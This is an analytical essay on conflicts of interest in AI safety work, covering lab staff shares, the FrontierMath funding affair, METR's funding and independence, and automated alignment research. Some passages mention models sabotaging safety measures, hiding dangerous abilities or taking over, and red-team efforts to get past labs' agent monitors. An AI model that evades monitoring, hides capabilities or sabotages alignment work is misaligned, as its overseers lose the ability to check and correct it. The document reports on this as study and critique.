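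Kokotajlo's opinions are hard to explain with a simple theory that people believe what their employer would like. Before he joined OpenAI, he expected AI with human-level abilities around 2050. By June 2024 he saw a 50 per cent chance of it arriving by 2027 and a 70 per cent chance that it would destroy humanity. The belief that powerful AI is near suits a company raising money to build it, but the belief that it will probably kill everyone is much less convenient. He told the *New York Times* that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but then changed very little.

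People can have a conflict of interest without owning shares in the company. In 2024 Altman had no stake in OpenAI and took a salary of $65,000, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had at least $2.8 billion invested in more than 400 other companies. They included Reddit, which had signed a deal with OpenAI, and the fusion company Helion, which was negotiating one. OpenAI said that Altman had not led the Reddit talks, and the *Journal* reported that he had withdrawn from those with Helion. Some of the directors who briefly removed him in 2023 had felt he told them too little about these holdings for them to see how he might benefit.

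### Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, according to NDTV. He would have reached six months at about the time of the listing. The number of shares he gave up is not public, but few people would have considered their value trivial.

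Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and said so at the time. In November the political scientist Rob Reich asked him about them at Stanford. Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was blood money. Reich said Coxon could take the moral high ground by giving up the shares. Coxon accepted this but said he would donate the money only if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him on his credibility, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking the question, and he agreed when Reich called that a dodge.

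Coxon's shares in OpenAI don't obviously count against what he says about the company. Listeners distrust a speaker who owns shares because they expect him to favour the company, but Coxon says that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives. If regulators or customers took him seriously, his shares would probably lose value, so he is arguing against his own financial interest.

People who regard warnings about AI as marketing would dispute this. They think telling investors that a product could end the world also tells them it is extremely powerful. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies that wanted to spread such warnings wouldn't discourage their own staff from giving them. That is a fair point about the companies, but it doesn't show how investors react.

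Coxon's remarks can't change the value of a trillion-dollar company much, so he has little to lose by criticising OpenAI or to gain by praising it.

Giving up shares is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Kokotajlo was ready to lose $1.7 million to speak freely, so it is hard to believe that he was posing, but he could still have been mistaken about every date he gave. Coxon's decision to leave before vesting is the same kind of evidence. If he now donated his OpenAI shares, the evidence for and against his claims about the company would not change.

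The shares would matter more if Coxon had to judge somebody's research. He told Reich that he was unsure he had been right to leave, that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. If he returned to OpenAI and had to decide whether a profitable project counted as safety work, the shares would give him a reason to say yes. Selling them first would be a sensible precaution, whether or not it improved his moral standing.

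### Evidence that employers shape opinion

Ngo's *What just happened?* is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of how working at a lab affects a person's thinking. He says he reacted to Altman's overhang argument by "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He calls this sycophancy, meaning that he avoided thoughts that would put him in conflict with powerful people. The plans for chip factories, which ended his trust in Altman, contradicted the argument more than he had been able to consider even as a hypothesis.

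He attributes it only partly to money. He says that Altman's voice and body language make him seem so earnest that people explain away the discrepancies. He also thinks that most alignment researchers at OpenAI got worse at dealing with dishonesty while they were there, though he and Kokotajlo got better at it. This is his own memory of his motives, and it fits neatly with his current argument that the whole field deceived itself. But it is also embarrassing to him, and it describes a particular belief and the moment he gave it up.

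Money also seems to have helped Ngo change his mind. When he considered how to advise his younger self, he wrote that it seemed difficult to get him past these habits without very direct exposure to the failures of prestigious institutions, "plus a bunch of money". This fits the difference between vested and unvested shares, since staff have a reason to keep quiet while they wait for their shares to vest and can more easily risk being unpopular once they have cashed them in. If so, the richest staff aren't necessarily the most biased.

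Geoffrey Irving led language-model work at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he thinks the arguments for doing it are correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He kept that opinion after leaving the labs, which counts a little against the idea that lab staff hold it only because of their pay, although he still has his own record to defend.

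A former communications employee at DeepMind has described steering its researchers away from talking about existential risk. Like the exit agreements, this is evidence about what researchers said in public, and their beliefs may not have changed. But new recruits learn partly from what senior colleagues are willing to say, so over the years this steering could also affect what researchers believe.

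### Which safety questions companies study

An employer can also influence research through the choice of topics. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the team picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. A paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

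By share of total papers, the companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while university researchers paid far more attention to ethics and bias. The team also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once a product is in use. Papers containing such words made up 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'.

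| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about misinformation a third as often as universities did, and about hallucinations twice as often. A commercial motive would explain this fairly well, since paying customers complain when a model makes things up, while misinformation mostly harms other people. It explains the row on persuasion less well, because companies studied persuasion about as often as universities did, even though a company that profits from engaging products has good reason to avoid the subject.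 The numbers are small, and a keyword search can miss relevant papers or include irrelevant ones. Universities with medical schools would also write more about medicine regardless of companies' motives.

Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, after adjusting for shared authorship. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, so the totals are weak evidence about the two companies whose staff have the most at stake financially. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus on alignment and testing before release to both commercial incentives and the belief that the greatest danger comes from what a future model might do by itself. Someone who holds that belief would study those topics without any financial reason. The team belongs to the AI Disclosures Project and recommends more disclosure, so it also has a position to defend.

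The study also covers only what companies published. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding work back from competitors. A company that never studied misinformation would look the same as one that studied it and didn't publish the results.

Neither side in this argument has produced a survey that isolates the effect of shares. Showing that lab staff are more optimistic than academics would not isolate it, because optimists are more likely to take lab jobs. A better survey would compare staff in similar jobs who joined at different times, since Benson observes that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 probably has a much larger fortune than a senior one who joined in early 2026. Researchers could ask them to classify the same projects and see whether the richer ones more often called a profitable project safety work.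 Early recruits may have joined for different reasons, so it would help to ask the same people again after they had sold most of their shares. Anthropic's restrictions on selling end in 2027, which would be a good opportunity to do this if staff could answer in confidence.

### Staff who object

Shares do not simply buy lab employees' agreement, since many employees still complain in public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development. Others recorded warnings for Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of AI. In September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's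 *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

About three weeks later OpenAI fired both of them, along with a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

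OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found the reasons given to the three researchers weak and probably a pretext, but he also cites reporting that the firings began with an investigation into leaks. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details, which OpenAI won't release. The firings could still discourage other employees from speaking up, because someone with millions of dollars left to vest might keep quiet even if she isn't sure that Wang is right.

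Most of the people in Palisade's interviews had already left their companies. Mowshowitz says, without giving figures, that this is typical because labs discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. The 1,100 signatures are better evidence on the point because they came from people who still had jobs to lose, although signing alongside a thousand colleagues is safer than speaking alone. An employee can also want the whole industry to slow down without wanting her own company to fall behind.

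Some people have resigned even though it was against their financial interests. Scripps News reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week, writing that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided its actions. Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Such departures reduce the share of worried staff among those who remain, even if nobody changes their mind. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and half of those leave, that share falls from 30 to 18 per cent.

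Wiblin thinks staff objections have a remarkable record of changing what AI companies do, partly because the companies fear losing people they need. Coxon, more cynically, says the labs only claim to support slowing down so that staff don't leave en masse. On either account, staff influence their employers as well as being influenced by them.

All these warnings are about how dangerous AI is, but lab staff also have to judge whether their own projects make it safer. A researcher can believe that AI may kill everyone and still be too generous about her critic. The belief may even make her more generous, because it would be painful to think that her work was adding to the danger. So the letters and resignations are good evidence that money doesn't determine people's general opinions about AI, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't affect how they classify research.

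Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, advises people to consult others outside the labs before taking a job at one. The timing is the best part of this advice because a candidate has no shares yet and no colleagues to disappoint. Outsiders have interests too, and some depend on funders who own shares in the same companies. A candidate could still ask outsiders what would count as a reason to leave, and write down the answer before her first shares vest.

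## Who pays the outside evaluators: Epoch AI and METR

Outside evaluators have no unvested lab shares, but they still need funding. Epoch AI and METR, two organisations whose measurements of AI many people rely on, are funded differently. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does paid work for AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them, refuses company money and relies mainly on donations. Critics have accused Epoch of depending on OpenAI and METR of depending on Anthropic, labs whose models they measure.

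### OpenAI's maths problems

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original maths problems so hard that the best models solved about 2 per cent of them. Epoch had paid mathematicians about $300 to $1,000 for their contributions. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25 per cent on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to say that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

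According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, nobody told the benchmark's contributors about OpenAI's funding, even on 20 December. The contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors, in case the answers leaked. The post's author believed that most of them took this to mean that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark.

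In January 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

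The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was to blame for their not knowing. Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch should have pushed harder from the start for permission to disclose the partnership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information.

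OpenAI therefore owned the problems used to test its own models. Besiroglu said that the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and training is only one way to gain an advantage from having the problems and answers. A company could also test several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that scored best. OpenAI's rivals couldn't do this because they had no access to the problems.

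Epoch decided to give OpenAI only the questions for the last 50 problems and keep the solutions. Citing a post by Elliot Glazer of Epoch, *bruce's shortform* pointed out that this set did not exist yet, so it could not have been used to check the score OpenAI announced in December.

Even now that the 50-problem set exists, it can reveal only a large advantage. A model that would score 25 per cent on problems of this difficulty without access to the answers would get five or fewer of the 50 right less than 1 per cent of the time. If a model scored 25 per cent on the other 250 problems but got only five of the 50 right, that would be good evidence that access to the answers had helped. But the first model would get ten or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so the 50 problems would probably not reveal that access to the answers had raised a score from 20 to 25 per cent.

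In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, on a different set of problems and probably with a different amount of computing power, so Epoch's result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Publishing the result counts in Epoch's favour, because it embarrassed a client that had already commissioned more work. OpenAI's money clearly affected what Epoch told people about the benchmark, but there is no good evidence that it affected how Epoch scored the models.

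### Whether a hard benchmark is safety work

Epoch AI describes FrontierMath as a way for the AI field and the public to understand and measure what models can do, and doesn't call it safety research. But many people who worry about AI rely on such measurements to estimate how soon dangerous systems might arrive. A government that learns early that models are improving fast has more time to prepare.

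On the other hand, a hard benchmark gives developers a target. The improvement from 2 to 25 per cent was also good publicity for o3. If a company uses the problems to choose between training methods, the benchmark fails the cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule against capability gains.

The answer depends on what OpenAI would have done without Epoch. It could have hired mathematicians itself and kept the results private. Compared with that, Epoch's involvement gave the public independent tests of every company's models without adding much to capabilities. But some of the mathematicians may have agreed only because they thought they were working for a neutral institute. If OpenAI couldn't have recruited them directly, Epoch's reputation helped it get work it couldn't otherwise have bought.

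The mathematicians were entitled to make this judgement themselves, whatever the right answer was. Some might have been happy to help the public measure AI but unwilling to write problems for OpenAI, and without disclosure they could not make that choice.

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work and builds simulated tasks for training AI agents. This is plainly capabilities work. It was an unpleasant surprise for people who had thought of Epoch as part of the safety community, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's money influenced Epoch. Epoch takes no position on AI policy and says in *Our funding* that its staff hold diverse opinions about how to handle AI, so it will probably attract some people who want AI to advance faster.

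Epoch's other clients include xAI, which paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, which paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. METR also hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark. Having several clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but it still has to stay on good terms with the industry because it sells evaluations to AI companies.

### METR's rules about money

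METR says in its *Featured Research* that it "does not accept compensation" for assessing the risks of AI systems and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens" from these companies, meaning free use of models that other customers pay for. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies save it money.

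METR's rule on donations used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". By late 2026, METR's *Why donate?* said that METR could not accept money given by frontier lab employees or at their direction.

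METR's first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a donor group that works through TED, the conference organisation. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. The donors METR names today include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several large American foundations, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, according to its *Updates*.

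Other evaluators think refusing payment is a mistake. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as larger and older industries do. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, for instance. A fee lets a company reward a lenient evaluator, but an evaluator that works for free depends on donors, who may have their own interests. Either way, the evaluator needs the company's permission to access its unreleased models.

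### Working inside Anthropic

METR once had no formal arrangement of this kind with any lab. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it wanted formal commitments on access. It got part of what it wanted in September 2026, when Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement that would let METR talk to Anthropic staff and read internal transcripts, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

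The agreement followed Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He wanted them to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The evidence of closeness comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted, and thinks METR would probably have to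 recuse itself under such a rule.

Gyges is right about authority, regardless of anybody's friendships or donations. A bank supervisor works for a regulator, so a bank that dislikes the supervisor's report can't dismiss the supervisor. Anthropic chose METR, agreed to eight weeks, and could decline to renew. If METR's staff value the access, for good reasons as well as selfish ones, they have an interest in keeping Anthropic willing to grant it.

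### Bass's allegation

The most prominent attack on METR's independence came from Kevin Bass, a Substack author. On 14 September 2026, he posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) asked Congress to investigate. The post soon had nearly 5 million views.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Bass, he put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they make up most of the portfolio. Good Ventures supports METR, partly through Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Bass concludes that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, and that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll". He also says the same money pays for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, so that Anthropic's allies spread fear of AI and then offer themselves as the remedy.

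Moskovitz replied that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given all their Anthropic shares to their foundation and would not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. METR still states publicly that it takes no company money.

The spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna confirmed the gift but would not name the nonprofit that received it, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Protos reports that Good Ventures' latest available tax filing groups its private investments into general categories and doesn't list Anthropic by name.

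| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic | Their own statement | Documented |
| They gave the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 | Their spokesman confirmed it | Documented |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Moskovitz said "our foundation"; the tax filing doesn't settle it | Likely |
| Good Ventures funds Coefficient's grants | It is Coefficient's founding partner, and the couple supplied most of the money | Documented |
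| Good Ventures or Coefficient funds METR | The press has reported it, but neither is among the donors METR names | Unconfirmed |
| The money makes METR kinder to Anthropic | Bass's post names no finding that METR softened | Inferred |

The most important link is unconfirmed. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* reports that METR receives money from both Good Ventures and Coefficient, but gives no amount and cites no specific grant. METR's own list of donors doesn't rule this out, because it ends with "many others" and wouldn't show a donor who had given through the Audacious Project or another pooled fund. Bass's claim about Tarbell is better supported, since Coefficient's records show $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors don't control its reporting.

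Bass also seems to have used the highest possible value for the shares. Forbes estimated that the gift was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass gives that figure without calling it a maximum. Good Ventures reported total assets of $10.1 billion. If that total included the Anthropic shares at an earlier estimate of $500 million, the foundation's other assets came to $9.6 billion. Revaluing the shares at $7.7 billion would make them 45 per cent of the portfolio, less than the majority Bass claimed. But by November, when Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, the same holding would have been worth $12 billion, or 56 per cent.

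Even if Coefficient supplied most of METR's budget, METR wouldn't depend heavily on Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, the foundation would lose 28 per cent of its assets. If it cut every grant in proportion and Coefficient supplied a tenth of METR's budget, METR would lose about 3 per cent of its income. If Coefficient supplied 60 per cent, METR would lose about 17 per cent, enough to cause layoffs. METR could publish how much it gets from each donor, which could greatly weaken the allegation or confirm much of it.

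Bass overlooked a more direct funding link between an Anthropic investor and METR. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organisations whose recommendations bring it money. That fund mostly directs the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists among Anthropic's early investors. Earlier, in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, just after he had bought a $500 million stake in Anthropic with stolen customer money. The $1.25 million was returned in 2024. People with Anthropic shares have therefore paid for METR's work, but this shows a conflict of interest at most, and the amounts from Tallinn are not public.

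### Looking for bias in METR's findings

If Bass is right, we would expect METR to treat Anthropic gently. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also found several. This is mildly reassuring, although the two short summaries METR published are too little to establish whether it was equally strict with both companies.

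METR also reviewed parts of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary of one review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. METR may simply have found the methods poor and the conclusion correct, though a cynic might say that it objected to details and avoided challenging a conclusion that suited Anthropic.

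On Bass's account, a finding of danger encourages the fear of AI that brings in donations, and a finding of little danger protects the shares. This theory fits almost any result, so it can't be tested by looking at METR's conclusions one at a time. Comparing companies would be more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so somebody with no money from Anthropic's investors could take the same evidence, remove the companies' names and see whether they came to the same ranking.

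Moskovitz, the donor, told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His foundation would lose money if a harsh METR report hurt Anthropic's shares, but given his public statement, he might still be pleased with the report. METR's staff would have to guess whether he cared more about the money or about safety. He made the statement on the day the shares listed, so he may partly have been trying to distance himself from the company.

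The evidence for close personal ties is much stronger than the evidence for financial control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. It says people generally handle these tensions in good faith, though the closeness at least looks like a conflict. Transformer has the same problem, and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and Tarbell its publisher.

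### The grant to OpenAI in 2017

People in this small circle had judged each other's labs before. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

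Open Philanthropy had to judge whether a large grant to OpenAI would make AI safer. It expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with the company, rather than from the money itself. This was an early version of the argument that careful people should stay near the frontier of AI development to have influence. Someone with no ties to OpenAI might have been more sceptical of the company, but would also have known much less about its researchers. The disclosure was unusually frank, which let later critics see exactly what they were criticising. However, it couldn't show whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant to a company whose staff its director had never met.

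The ties are now to Anthropic. Dario Amodei runs it, Daniela Amodei is its president, and Karnofsky works there. When Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR in 2024, METR's *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president. By then, Open Philanthropy also barred its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, according to its summary of the policy. This stops a grant officer from profiting personally, but it doesn't apply to shares that the organisation's main donors gave to a foundation.

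### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give away far more money than Moskovitz has. All seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put these pledges at $37.8 billion in total, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Anthropic listed in November at about four times that valuation. It also matches shares that employees donate, and about half of its staff take part, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*.

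Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion to give. TNW, a technology news site, calculates that giving away a tenth of this each year would come to $37 billion, about five times what Coefficient has directed since 2014. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for this money.

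TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises concerns about a lab's own workforce becoming the main source of funding for the organisations meant to oversee it. Neither argument depends on a secret plan. An Anthropic researcher may sincerely want her employer to face tough inspection and give a million dollars towards it, but the inspectors will still have more to spend in years when Anthropic does well.

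METR's current rule covers only part of this. METR turns down a donation that an Anthropic employee makes or directs. But if an employee gives to a general AI safety fund without naming a recipient, and the fund's managers decide to support METR, the money still comes from Anthropic shares even though no lab employee directed it to METR. The rule, as worded on METR's donation page, also doesn't mention former lab employees who kept their shares.

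Donations can also influence what counts as safety research, perhaps more than they influence any evaluator. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blaming "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks promotes a rival research agenda, so he has a stake in this too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe the temptation for academics: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A student who goes into interpretability because of the funding may do excellent work and sincerely come to believe that it's the most important kind of safety research. If Anthropic's staff become the largest donors in the field, projects that resemble Anthropic's own could benefit in the same way without anyone at the company asking for it.

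### What would remove which conflict

Disclosure would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath affair. If the mathematicians had known who was paying, they could have refused to take part or asked for more money. Disclosure would not have changed OpenAI's access to the solutions. In the coin jar experiments, disclosing a conflict made the advice worse, but disclosure can also help critics. Gyges used METR's frank statement about its social ties to argue against METR, which is how disclosure should work. Moskovitz and Tuna could help by naming the nonprofit that holds their shares.

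Recusal works for conflicts that belong to one person. METR can keep someone off a review of Anthropic if their husband works there. But recusal can't remove conflicts that come from METR's donors or its need for access. And if everyone with a close friend at a lab had to withdraw, METR might not have enough experts left to do the review.

Pooled funding can protect an evaluator from a donor who wants a favour. Suppose ten donors each put $1 million into a fund whose managers choose the grants. If one donor dislikes METR's latest report and leaves, the fund loses a tenth of its money, and METR needn't know who left. The protection disappears if all ten donors are rich because of Anthropic, since a fall in its shares would hit them all at once. Pooling also makes the original source of the money harder to see, as the uncertainty about METR's funders shows. A fund could reduce both problems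 by publishing how much of its money comes from AI shares and capping it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, goes further by proposing auditor independence for outside audits of AI companies. Illinois SB 315, a measure on frontier AI, requires it. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois measure in May 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #168*. Rules like those for accountants would deal with auditors who own shares in a lab or have relatives there. They would be less help with a foundation two steps away that owns shares in a lab and funds the auditor's work, unless they also covered donors.

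A legal duty to admit auditors would address the biggest weakness in METR's agreement, because a lab could no longer end the inspections by declining to renew the agreement. But if a lab could choose from five approved firms, each firm would have a reason to be the one that gives the least trouble. A regulator could instead assign the firms and pay them from a fee charged to all the labs. The auditors would then not need Anthropic's goodwill or its investors' donations, though they would have to please the regulator.

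These rules might not cover a benchmark like FrontierMath, because Epoch wasn't auditing anybody. A company that wants a hard test could still commission one and keep the answers. Epoch could refuse such terms, or it could keep the solutions to itself and ask several rival companies to share the cost.

The hardest conflict to remove is the shared outlook of people who trained together, worked at the same few organisations and read each other's posts. Independence rules can stop an evaluator from owning shares, but they can't make her doubt an assumption that all her colleagues hold. Transformer reports that many safety researchers avoid academic journals because peer review is slow. A three-month review may well come too late for an evaluation of one model, but METR could pay sceptical academics to review its general methods between evaluations, whether or not they approve of them.

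## Automated alignment research and training pauses

Gyges thinks METR has too few people to be a real check on Anthropic. Researchers' time also limits how much safety work the labs can do. The labs hope to get around this with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the alignment research. But the same systems can help build more powerful models, so somebody has to decide which kind of work they are doing. That decision could matter more during a pause. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training and let other work continue.

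### Each generation helps to align the next

The plan starts with a model that people can still check themselves. Once they trust it enough, they run many copies to look for ways to align a slightly more capable model. That model then does the research to align its own successor, and so on. Each model only has to help align one slightly more capable than itself, so nobody has to align a vastly superhuman system in one step.

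In 2026, Sam Marks of Anthropic set out three conditions for using each AI system to help align the next. The system must not take over, must not sabotage the work, and must be capable enough to help. This is less than full alignment, since a model that flatters its users might still meet all three. But every generation has to meet them. If each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that five in a row will is 77 per cent.

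*Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside Anthropic, argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as a human could do it too. At the start of 2025 people wrote most of the research code by hand, and by the time of the essay Claude was writing almost all of it. Anthropic has also warned about sabotage, in which models might interfere with their own safety measures or hide dangerous abilities. It says this matters most for the first systems to run important alignment projects on their own. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, doubts that systems will be adequately aligned once they are much more capable and independent.

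The plan could also fail without sabotage, as Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry that research will look convincing but contain errors nobody notices, leading people to release a misaligned system they believe is safe. They think this is likely because alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. They set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, since people would then at least know that they had failed. Marks could reply that a system whose errors nobody can catch isn't capable enough to meet his conditions, but people would then need some way to tell whether a system met them.

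### A researcher that can do either job

To do alignment research, a system has to read papers, form a hypothesis, write training code, run experiments and judge the results, just as a capabilities researcher does. In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls making models better at alignment research "obviously extremely similar" to making them better at capabilities research. He expects this work to speed up AI self-improvement much more than its supporters think. He says that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

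Two existing tests show how similar automated alignment research is to capabilities research. In PostTrainBench, AI agents train small language models to do better on question-answering tests (included in a survey of the field in Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). In Anthropic's largest published study of automated alignment research, agents train small language models to do better on tests of deception and similar faults. An agent that is good at either task will probably be good at the other.

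Supporters of the plan reply that AI's skill at alignment research and its skill at capabilities research may diverge. Most capabilities research can be scored, for example by the share of programming problems a model solves, and companies can train AI on anything they can score. Nobody has a score for the soundness of an argument that a model is safe. If AI becomes good at the scored kind of research anyway, deliberately teaching it the kind that is hard to check would help alignment more than capabilities. Ngo thinks people use this reply to justify work that mainly advances capabilities, and promises a rebuttal in a later essay.

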